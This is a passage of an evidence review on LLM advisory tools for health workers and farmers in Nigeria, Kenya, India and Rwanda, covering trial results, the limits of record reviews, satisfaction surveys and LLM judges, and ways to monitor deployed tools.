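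A reviewer who sees only the notes can check whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker recorded the right ones. In this study, the academics could also read the on-site doctor's notes, which should have reduced the problem, but most reviews of past records have no second description of the patient.

GPT-5 also rated the plans from written records but, unlike the academics, found no clear improvement in the revised plans. For the larger group of patients, its ratings showed reductions of 1.1 points in short-term harm and 2.0 points in long-term harm, neither distinguishable from zero. Judging from records therefore does not always favour the revised plan. But GPT-5 rated 96% of the original plans as likely to cause short-term harm, so it may have been too critical to detect modest improvements.

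Research from before language models gives mixed evidence on how far to trust records. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* notes that in developing countries, record reviews agree poorly with results from standardized patients, who are actors trained to present the same symptoms to each clinician. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* cites studies using undercover standardized patients, in which nearly a third of the recorded physical examination steps had never happened.

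Research on village health workers is more favourable to record reviews. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* cites a comparison of record reviews with direct observation and re-examination by a trained clinician. The results were broadly similar, though the records overstated quality on some measures. These workers follow fixed rules for a few common childhood illnesses, so a short form can capture most of what matters. An adult with several vague complaints is much harder to describe on paper.

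This affects how much we can rely on other studies of AI advice. In the Kenyan study by Agweyu and colleagues, for example, reviewers judged that 99% of the tool's management guidance followed local guidelines. But they worked from written records, so we can't tell from that figure how often the guidance suited patients whose main symptom was missing from the notes. Menon and colleagues partly avoided this problem in Rwanda by giving doctors transcripts of whole consultations.

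### Other clinics and newer models

In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. The results are a good reason not to expand this tool, but they are weaker evidence about what other tools could do elsewhere.

The clinics had more staff than a typical public clinic in Nigeria, and the community clinic could always reach a doctor remotely. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) say in their slides that the health workers were also better trained than average. Less experienced workers might gain more from the feedback because they make more mistakes, or gain less because they are worse at judging it.

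The patients were also more varied than those these health workers are trained to treat. In 77% of cases, the worker would normally have sent the patient to a doctor. In many of these cases, the most useful advice might have been whether and how urgently to refer the patient. The researchers planned to test whether feedback improved referral decisions, but the paper does not report the result.

Because the health workers treated no one, they faced no patients demanding antibiotics and had no reason to sell extra drugs. They also knew that researchers would examine their plans. Most plans called for treatment only after a positive test. In everyday practice, health workers may give more unnecessary drugs, which would give the LLM more mistakes to correct. But they may not follow its advice if a patient is asking for the drug.

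The sources also differ on which model the study used. Sautmann and colleagues name GPT-4 in the World Bank's reproducibility package, but Abaluck's registry entry (2025) gives an exact version, o1-mini from September 2024, and states that the researchers used it in all cases. The registry is more likely to be right because it is so specific. OpenAI designed o1-mini as a small, cheap model for reasoning tasks, so it was not the strongest model available even when the study began.

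A current model would probably make fewer poor suggestions. The researchers could test this without recruiting new patients by giving the original 660 notes to a newer model and comparing its suggestions with the on-site doctors' plans. They already ran a similar test with o1-mini, replacing the health workers' descriptions of symptoms with the doctors'. The new test would show whether the advice had improved, but not whether health workers would follow it. Other teams would need permission to use the patient records, which are not public.

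## From better clinical decisions to patient outcomes in Kenya

The Nigerian study could not show whether the LLM's feedback helped patients recover, because the on-site doctors treated every patient. In two studies at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the clinicians who used the LLM tool, AI Consult, also treated the patients, so the studies could show whether it helped them recover. In both, reviewers judged that clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but patients did not clearly recover better.

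### How an alert reaches the clinician

Clinicians used Penda's first, on-request version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits. They might skip it if a case seemed familiar, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The version in both studies checks every visit automatically:

1. The clinician fills in part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and clicks on something else.
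2. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name, along with Penda's instructions.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. If the clinician changes the record, GPT-4o checks it again.

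The timing of the check matters. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin. The clinician had recorded only tonsillitis, but added anaemia to the diagnosis after the tool pointed it out.

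### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report that 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579, so someone probably swapped two digits.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table covers visits from March onwards, and its last two columns are calculated from the other two. For treatment, avoiding one error per 13.9 visits means the error rate fell by 7.2 percentage points. That is a 12.7% relative reduction, so the error rate without the tool was about 57%.

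| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The tool had less effect at first. In February, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda also ran the tool on the records of clinicians who didn't have it, without showing them the alerts, to compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with the tool were ignoring many alerts.

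Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. It also asked them to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicines. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% at the start to 35% at the end, so clinicians may have learned to avoid some mistakes.

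These results probably reflect some real improvement, but the physicians saw only what the clinician wrote, which is the same weakness that the Nigerian study exposed. By the end, notes typically had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician can also clear some alerts by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

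The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits in which the last treatment check was red, but also in 34% of those in which it was green.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The calls also showed that patients can be poor judges of treatment. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug.

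OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. The fall in errors drew wide press coverage. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026) warned against celebrating before the evidence was complete.

### The randomized trial

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It had independent reviewers and much more complete follow-up than the first. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, saw patients at 16 Penda clinics. Of these officers, 52 were randomly assigned to use AI Consult, which now ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

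Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits and preferred those written with the tool. The adjusted odds ratios for a better rating were 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. If half of the treatment plans were good without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 63% were good with it.

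Some of this improvement may be only in the officers' notes. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them, so a reviewer might credit an officer with advice that the patient never heard.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds ratio is

**(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08**

which slightly favours care without the tool. The trial's main result, which adjusts for the clinic and the officer, is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. That favours the tool, though the interval includes no effect.

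### Why the adjusted result points the other way

A raw comparison can mislead if patients with the tool were more often at clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
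| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The combined rate is higher with the tool only because most patients in the tool group were at the high-risk clinic. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion and gives an odds ratio of about 0.8. If each group had half its patients at each clinic, the rates would be 2.5% without the tool and 2.0% with it.

The real trial did have a very uneven mix. Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic in the first study, but the trial's paper does not describe balancing the officers by clinic. These four clinics were among the most uneven:

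| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |

The paper does not give the failure rate at each clinic, so readers cannot check whether the riskier clinics had more patients with the tool. Differences between officers could also have contributed. An officer with many patients and many failures counts heavily in the raw comparison, but the adjusted analysis treats those failures as partly due to the officer and gives them less weight.

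The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it corrects for some of the chance imbalance between the groups. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, though this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall result, especially for clinics with few failures.

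The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients in the AI group actually had failures, but a reader could easily conclude that fewer did.

### Prescriptions, blood pressure and diabetes

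If officers were treating patients better, some of the change should be visible in what they prescribed and diagnosed. The trial found little:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of 38 °C or more who got antibiotics | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
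| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) |
| At risk of diabetes and tested for it | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98). The researchers suggest that the tool helped officers recognize that some of these patients already had diabetes. The published counts offer little support for this, because officers with the tool classified 131 fewer patients as at risk, but the number diagnosed with diabetes was almost the same in the two groups (32 and 33). The diagnosis counts may leave out people diagnosed before the visit. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

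The comparisons for malaria drugs and antibiotics include so few patients that they could miss a substantial change. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) also lists referrals for more advanced care among the planned outcomes, but the published paper reports referral rates only for children sent to a nutritionist.

Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15 per patient (interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the model cost $0.04. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* attributes the saving to the choice of cheaper drugs. The saving is only a promising sign, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and the model's running cost excludes software and staff.

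### Why better plans may not have changed recovery

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Many had coughs, fevers and other common illnesses that pass without much treatment. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, but in the trial, treatment failed for only 2% of patients seen without it. Most errors evidently do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks.

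A rough calculation shows how small an effect to expect. Suppose that treatment errors caused every failure, and that the tool prevented harmless and dangerous errors equally well. The 12.7% reduction in treatment errors would then lower the failure rate to

**2.0% × (1 − 0.127) = 1.75%**

or about 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is ten fewer per 1,000. The trial would therefore probably have missed the benefit even if the first study's result was exactly right. Detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

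The tool could do better than this if it mostly prevented dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do. Penda reviewed two deaths from the first study, one in each group. GPT-4o had returned red alerts for both patients. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have access to the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda judged that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

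Fourteen days is also too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later. The benefits of treating high blood pressure also take years to appear, but the short follow-up is a less convincing explanation there. Officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat the condition more often, so there is no obvious way the tool would help these patients later.

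A good plan may also fail to help a patient whose family can't afford the drug or get to the hospital. This is probably less of a problem at Penda than at many rural clinics, because Penda's clinics have their own pharmacies and laboratories. In a clinic that often runs out of drugs, better plans might help patients even less.

Officers may also have used the advice too little, since they fully followed only about a fifth of the severe alerts. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the first study most of the benefit came after Penda began coaching.

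The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so many of the same officers probably took part in both. Some of those assigned to work without AI Consult may have just used it for up to 11 weeks. If they learned from its alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned.

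The researchers suggest that Penda's regular audits and feedback left less room for improvement than elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with a treatment error rate of 57%, unless many of those errors were minor. Clinics with weaker care may have more to gain, but they may also lack the staff to coach clinicians and fix the software.

The simplest explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The lack of clear change in prescriptions and blood pressure fits this explanation, as does the Nigerian study, in which doctors who had met the patients saw little benefit. The trial's results are also consistent with a real but small improvement in care.

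### Safety and the case for using it

The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They found no sign that AI Consult was unsafe. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could not rule out a rare harm.

A small benefit could still justify a tool this cheap. If AI Consult prevents 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, the model costs $16 per failure prevented, plus the cost of software, coaching and clinicians' time. In the first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink as clinicians get used to the alerts or the software gets faster.

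A newer model would probably write better alerts than GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly for its speed. It could prevent more of the serious mistakes, but most patients at these clinics would recover without it.

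## What user reports and conversation logs miss

Researchers in Nairobi had to phone more than 9,000 patients to find out whether AI Consult had helped them. Developers who run an assistant outside a trial rarely do this. They usually rely on users' ratings and complaints, continued use, conversation logs, and another language model's scores of the answers. Ratings and complaints can reveal a failure only if users notice it, and users often can't.

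### What one farmer can learn from a harvest

Suppose a farmer's yield varies from season to season with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, because of rain, pests and luck. She follows a chatbot's advice in some seasons and not in others, then compares the two averages. If the advice changes her yield by 10%, the number of seasons of each kind she needs for that difference to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, is

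**2 × (2 × 30% ÷ 10%)² = 72**

To detect a 10% change in her crop, a farmer would need 72 seasons with the advice and 72 without, which would take 72 years at two seasons a year. Even then, she would have only about an even chance of detecting it, because luck would push the measured difference below the 10% threshold about half the time. Detecting a 30% change would take eight seasons with the advice and eight without. She might therefore recognize disastrous advice after a few years, but she has no practical way to detect advice that reduces her crop by a tenth.

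Comparing this harvest with the last one is quicker but misleading. If the advice lowers yields by 10% and the variation is bell-shaped, about 41% of the farmers who start following it will still harvest more than they did the season before, and some of them will probably thank the chatbot for the increase.

Patients also have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. Nothing in the answer would prompt the patient to look for the missing warning.

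### Satisfied health workers

Trained users can also miss problems. In the Nigerian clinic study, health workers answered three yes-or-no questions about the LLM's feedback after each visit and a longer questionnaire when they left the study. The table compares some of their answers with what Abaluck and colleagues measured.

| What health workers reported | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
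| The LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits | On-site doctors found errors in 64.2% of the original plans and 0.9 points fewer of the revised ones, a difference that could be chance |
| The LLM made an error in 0.5% of visits | An average of 1.3 suggestions per patient would have moved the plan further from the doctor's |
| 17 of 19 trusted its advice when they left | They followed 37% of the suggestions that moved plans towards the doctor's and 34% of those that moved them away |

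A developer with only the left-hand column would probably have expanded the service.

The workers had noticed more errors than they reported. On leaving, ten of 18 (56%) agreed that the LLM's feedback contained errors. This doesn't directly contradict the 0.5%, which is a share of visits, but that share is only about three of the 642 visits with an answer. If each of the ten workers had seen just one error during a study visit, ten visits (1.6%) would have had errors.

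Abaluck and colleagues suggest that paperwork may account for the gap, because workers had to write an explanation if they reported an error but not if they answered "no". This is plausible, especially for a worker with another patient waiting, though they did not test it by removing the requirement. Workers may also have thought of small mistakes as errors only when someone asked about the feedback as a whole.

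Community health workers in Rajasthan, India, were just as satisfied with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a deployment in which 20 workers sent 1,761 messages over about three and a half months. The chatbot attached a poll to a fifth of its answers, and 95.7% of the responses rated the answer helpful. Of the 18 workers interviewed, only one had noticed a conflict between the chatbot's answers and what she knew. She described two cases, and according to the researchers the chatbot was right in both.

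The chatbot probably made some mistakes. Before the deployment, two doctors reviewed samples of its answers and gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. The workers checked it at first, mostly by asking questions whose answers they already knew, but they checked less as their trust grew. This kind of check can reveal errors in basic facts, but it can't cover the unfamiliar questions the workers most need help with.

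### What farmer surveys can show

The most encouraging figures come from farmers. The survey company 60 Decibels asks people how likely they are to recommend a service, from 0 to 10. The recommendation score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. Collis and colleagues report that more than 800 farmers in Kenya and Bihar gave the five AI advisory services an average score of about 60, compared with scores for other digital farming services of 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

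60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya. The app's Net Promoter Score was 63, with 67% of users answering 9 or 10 and 4% answering 6 or less. 78% said the advice had made their latest season "much better", and 90% reported no challenges with the app. 60 Decibels' summary of the same survey, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, reports that 99% find the advice trustworthy.

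These farmers evidently like the service, but the survey can't show that their harvests or incomes rose. It had no comparison group and relied on farmers' own judgment of how the advice had affected a single season. Only 19% of the people approached took part, and the interviews averaged 40 minutes. A farmer who had given up on the app after bad advice may have been less willing to spend that long talking about it. Half of the participants had been to a university or polytechnic, as had 30% of those in the larger survey, so neither group represents the typical smallholder.

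Two comparisons within the FarmerChat survey suggest that satisfaction partly reflects what people expect. Farmers who had never used a similar service (83% of those surveyed) reported fewer problems than those who had. 60 Decibels suggests this may be because they had nothing to compare FarmerChat with. Women gave FarmerChat a much higher score than men (75 versus 57), although a smaller share of them found all of its information easy to understand (58% versus 66%). A developer who tracked only satisfaction would have concluded that the app worked better for women and might have missed that they needed simpler language.

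Surveys are more useful for problems that farmers can observe directly, such as a shop having no lime. In the larger survey, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies.

### The FarmerChat trials

Two randomized trials will test whether FarmerChat changes what farmers do and earn, but neither has published results. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers the Kenyan trial, which covers 600 villages in Nakuru County and has a planned sample of 3,000. The researchers assigned the villages to four groups of 150, which receive FarmerChat, a motivational video, both, or neither. The programme runs until the end of December 2026 and the study until March 2027. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions, while yields and income are secondary outcomes.

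The Ethiopian trial started later and ends in January 2028. Its 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, titled *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, describes 317 villages with about 2,600 farming households. In a third of the villages, government farm advisers learn to use FarmerChat. In another third, the advisers also introduce it to farmers. The remaining villages receive neither the training nor the introduction.

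Even a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. The researchers calculate that they have an 80% chance of detecting a change in annual farm revenue of 21,900 birr, or about 21% of the average. They put this at 0.18 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 122,000 birr, more than the average revenue of 103,346 birr. Revenue varies far more across households than one farmer's yield varies over time, because farms differ in size as well as luck. The trial would probably not detect a gain like the 10% rise in profits from the Nigerian rice app, so FarmerChat could be worth its cost even if the trial finds no clear change in revenue.

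### Continued use and conversation logs

People can keep using an assistant that does them no good. In Nigeria, all 19 health workers who answered a question about future use said they wanted to use the LLM. In the Kenyan business trial, the weaker owners, whose results suffered, sent slightly more messages on average than the stronger ones. An owner in trouble has more to ask about, so heavy use could mean that things are going badly.

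Conversation logs are better at revealing some failures, especially those in the conversation itself. In Rajasthan, speech recognition turned a question about a baby's slow breathing (*saans*) into one about a slow mother-in-law (*saas*). The chatbot pointed out the likely mistake and answered the intended question. Logs also contain every refusal. In this deployment, the chatbot answered "I don't know" to 16.4% of clinical questions.

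A log can reveal more if it includes what the user did next. Penda learned this way that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Most chat logs end with the assistant's answer. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier on the Kenyan owners' messages, and it could not distinguish weaker owners from stronger ones. A developer with the same logs but no data on the owners' profits would probably have had no warning that the assistant was hurting one group.

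Logs also omit questions that people are afraid to ask. One health worker in Rajasthan wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that someone could trace the question to her and the woman concerned. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced the chatbot was writing the replies. Closer monitoring could make people more afraid to ask unless they know who reads their conversations.

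### LLM judges on Rwandan health questions

Developers can't pay experts to read every conversation, so many use an LLM judge. Williams and colleagues tested five judges on about 3,000 answers from the Rwandan benchmark, which six local clinicians had also graded. The researchers counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on the five-point scale.

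| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency | Change in its distance from human scores in Kinyarwanda (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | −0.13 |

Four of the five judges moved further from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda, though Claude's shift was small.

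Combining judges helped only slightly. The best panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, but it may do worse on new questions because the researchers chose each judge's weight to fit these same human scores. A panel that gave every judge equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion.

All the judges failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score even though the local clinicians saw bias in some. A developer who relied on these judges could report that an assistant was free of bias because the judges couldn't detect any. Claude and Gemini also favoured long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did, so a developer could score higher by making advice longer and harder to use.

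The main reason to use language models as judges is that they cost less. Grading an answer in Kinyarwanda cost about 12 cents with Claude, the most expensive judge, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. Human graders are also an imperfect standard, because they often disagreed with each other and favoured answers written by people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that when a judge disagrees with the clinicians, the judge could be right.

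Judges' ratings can sometimes be a useful warning. GPT-5's ratings in the Nigerian study showed no clear improvement in the revised plans, and were closer to the on-site doctors' view than to the academics'. But a judge that reads only the advice could hardly have predicted the Kenyan owners' losses, since both groups received similar suggestions.

### Newer tests of LLM judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, with large differences between tasks. Evidence from other languages is less reassuring. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-4o's agreement with people on overall quality was almost no better than chance (kappa 0.03), and agreement was weaker in some low-resource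 languages.

Average scores can also hide differences in what judges and experts notice. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) used 781 real questions from pregnant women in India. The judge's scores were comparable to the experts', but the experts' written comments revealed systematic differences.

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether three language models, including GPT-5 Mini, could spot incomplete medical answers when used as judges. They measured how often a judge would rate a complete answer above an incomplete one. Guessing would give 50%, and the judges scored between 49% and 66%, depending on the model, instructions and dataset.

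Clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which is about what they would need if they picked answers at random. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's assessment was that it lacked a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. The judge's point is reasonable, so some of these disagreements may reflect different priorities rather than a failure to understand the question.

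Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight language models as judges on German hospital documents. In letters to patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The judge that caught 90% agreed least with the experts overall. Swapping the order of two summaries made judges reverse between 17% and 34% of their choices.

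DeLucia's and Pakull's groups used smaller or open-weight models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well be better judges. But even those models could not determine from an answer whether a farmer found the fertilizer or a patient took the tablets.

### Follow-up calls

Calling users after they have had time to act can supply this missing information. Penda's first study reached about 39% of patients by phone, while the later trial's main analysis included 96% of enrolled patients. Treatment failed for about one patient in 48, so calling a few dozen would be unlikely to reveal a change in the failure rate, but it could find individual cases for a doctor to investigate.

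Menon and colleagues plan a follow-up in Rwanda that would link each patient's later condition to a specific referral decision, which a satisfaction rating doesn't do.

60 Decibels did something similar with FarmerChat. Its interviewers, who had not seen the app's answers, reminded farmers of their recent questions and asked what they had done. Two-thirds had taken some action. When analysts compared those actions with the logged answers, 39% matched completely, 41% partly and 20% not at all. In one case, FarmerChat had recommended breeding black soldier flies, but the farmer had bought pesticide.

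Another farmer had asked FarmerChat how many meals a dairy cow needs, and it recommended two or three balanced meals a day. On the call, the farmer reported raising the daily feed from 50 to 70 kg, adding young maize plants and getting 22 litres of milk instead of 18. FarmerChat had not recommended either change in its logged answer. It is also unclear whether the extra milk covered the cost of the extra feed. Asking about costs would have made the call much more informative.

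### Farm advisers and field staff

Someone who visits many farms can learn faster than any one farmer, because they can compare neighbours who had the same weather. If yields on neighbouring farms have a standard deviation of 15% within a season, detecting a 10% effect at two standard errors takes 2 × (2 × 15% ÷ 10%)² = 18 farmers who follow the advice and 18 who don't, all in that season. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike, which is unlikely when farmers choose whether to follow the advice.

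According to *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024), a government adviser in Kenya may serve 1,000 to 5,000 farmers, too many to visit regularly. Lead farmers, who pass on advice to 15 to 30 neighbours, could check on farms more easily. FarmerChat's feedback system collected thumbs up or down, star ratings and optional comments. Adding a short harvest report from lead farmers would show its developers how crops turned out, which a thumbs up doesn't indicate.

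No one appears to have directly measured how many failures farm advisers pass on. But field staff who asked the Rajasthan chatbot 374 questions before its launch marked nine answers as inaccurate. Three of those errors came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses, and the team corrected them with answers that doctors had checked. Ordinary users would have had little reason to doubt an official dose.

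### Expert review and corrections

The Rajasthan chatbot also forwarded questions it couldn't answer to 15 nurses, and it needed three of them to agree before it sent a reply. Only 19 of the 264 forwarded questions got a reply, after an average of about 59 hours. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The nurses had little reason to take part, and they agreed to answer only 1,491 of 6,915 requests. They weren't paid, some feared that colleagues would judge their mistakes, and the chatbot sent the same thanks whether they answered correctly or wrote that they didn't know. Paying a nurse on duty and requiring a single answer might work better, but this kind of review covers only the questions that the model flags as ones it can't answer, so the nurses never see its confident wrong answers.

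Nurses at Noora Health, a nonprofit that supports patients and their families in India, correct a language model's labels as part of their normal work. They answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. The model flags possible emergencies, and a nurse who disagrees can correct the label. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how these corrections gave the organization a running count of false alarms and missed emergencies.

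The nurses' corrections showed that false alarms had become a problem. But on a separate set of 427 test messages that two clinicians had carefully labelled, the original system caught only 56.5% of the emergencies, while its replacement caught 81.0%. In the new system, the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) only identifies symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and fixed rules written by clinicians decide whether the case is an emergency. Clinicians can trace a mistake to a missing symptom or a faulty rule and correct it without retesting the whole system. Since launch, the system has handled 152,421 messages and clinicians have added 48 rules.

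Nurses' corrections probably still understate the errors. The new system's false-alarm rate is 17.8% in use, but its published scores on the test messages imply that about 38% of its emergency flags were wrong. The two figures may not be comparable because the mix of messages differs, but Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure can mislabel messages. Having clinicians relabel a random sample every month would show how many errors the nurses miss. Someone would still have to call the women with real emergencies to learn whether they reached a hospital.

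## Monitoring that measures results for each group of users

Follow-up calls and corrections from nurses can uncover individual failures, but they can't show whether users would have done better without the tool, or whether it helps some users and harms others. Deployment monitoring, which measures how a system performs for its users after release, can answer both questions if the developer plans for this beforehand.

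The table matches each kind of failure to a measurement that would probably have revealed it. The costs are rough estimates.

| Failure | Measurement that would reveal it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A second examiner sees a few hundred of the same people and describes their situations independently, and the developer runs the model on both descriptions | Moderate: few cases, but each takes a skilled examiner's time |
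| Wrong local assumptions | Local experts grade a random sample of answers, and callers ask users whether they could get what the answer recommended | Low: about $4,600 for 500 answers at the $9.17 that grading one in Kinyarwanda cost, plus the calls |
| Poor choice of suggestions | Surveys record what users adopted and how they fared, and analysts compare them with people who don't have the tool, at each level of baseline performance | High: repeated surveys of hundreds or thousands of users |
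| Accepted errors | Experts grade the advice, and software records whether the user changed the plan after seeing it | Moderate: the logs cost almost nothing, but the experts' time does not |
| Better plans without better outcomes | Callers follow up random samples of people served with and without the tool | Highest: often tens of thousands of people |

It makes sense to start with the local review, since it can stop a bad tool before anyone pays for a large follow-up.

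### How a clinic service could do it

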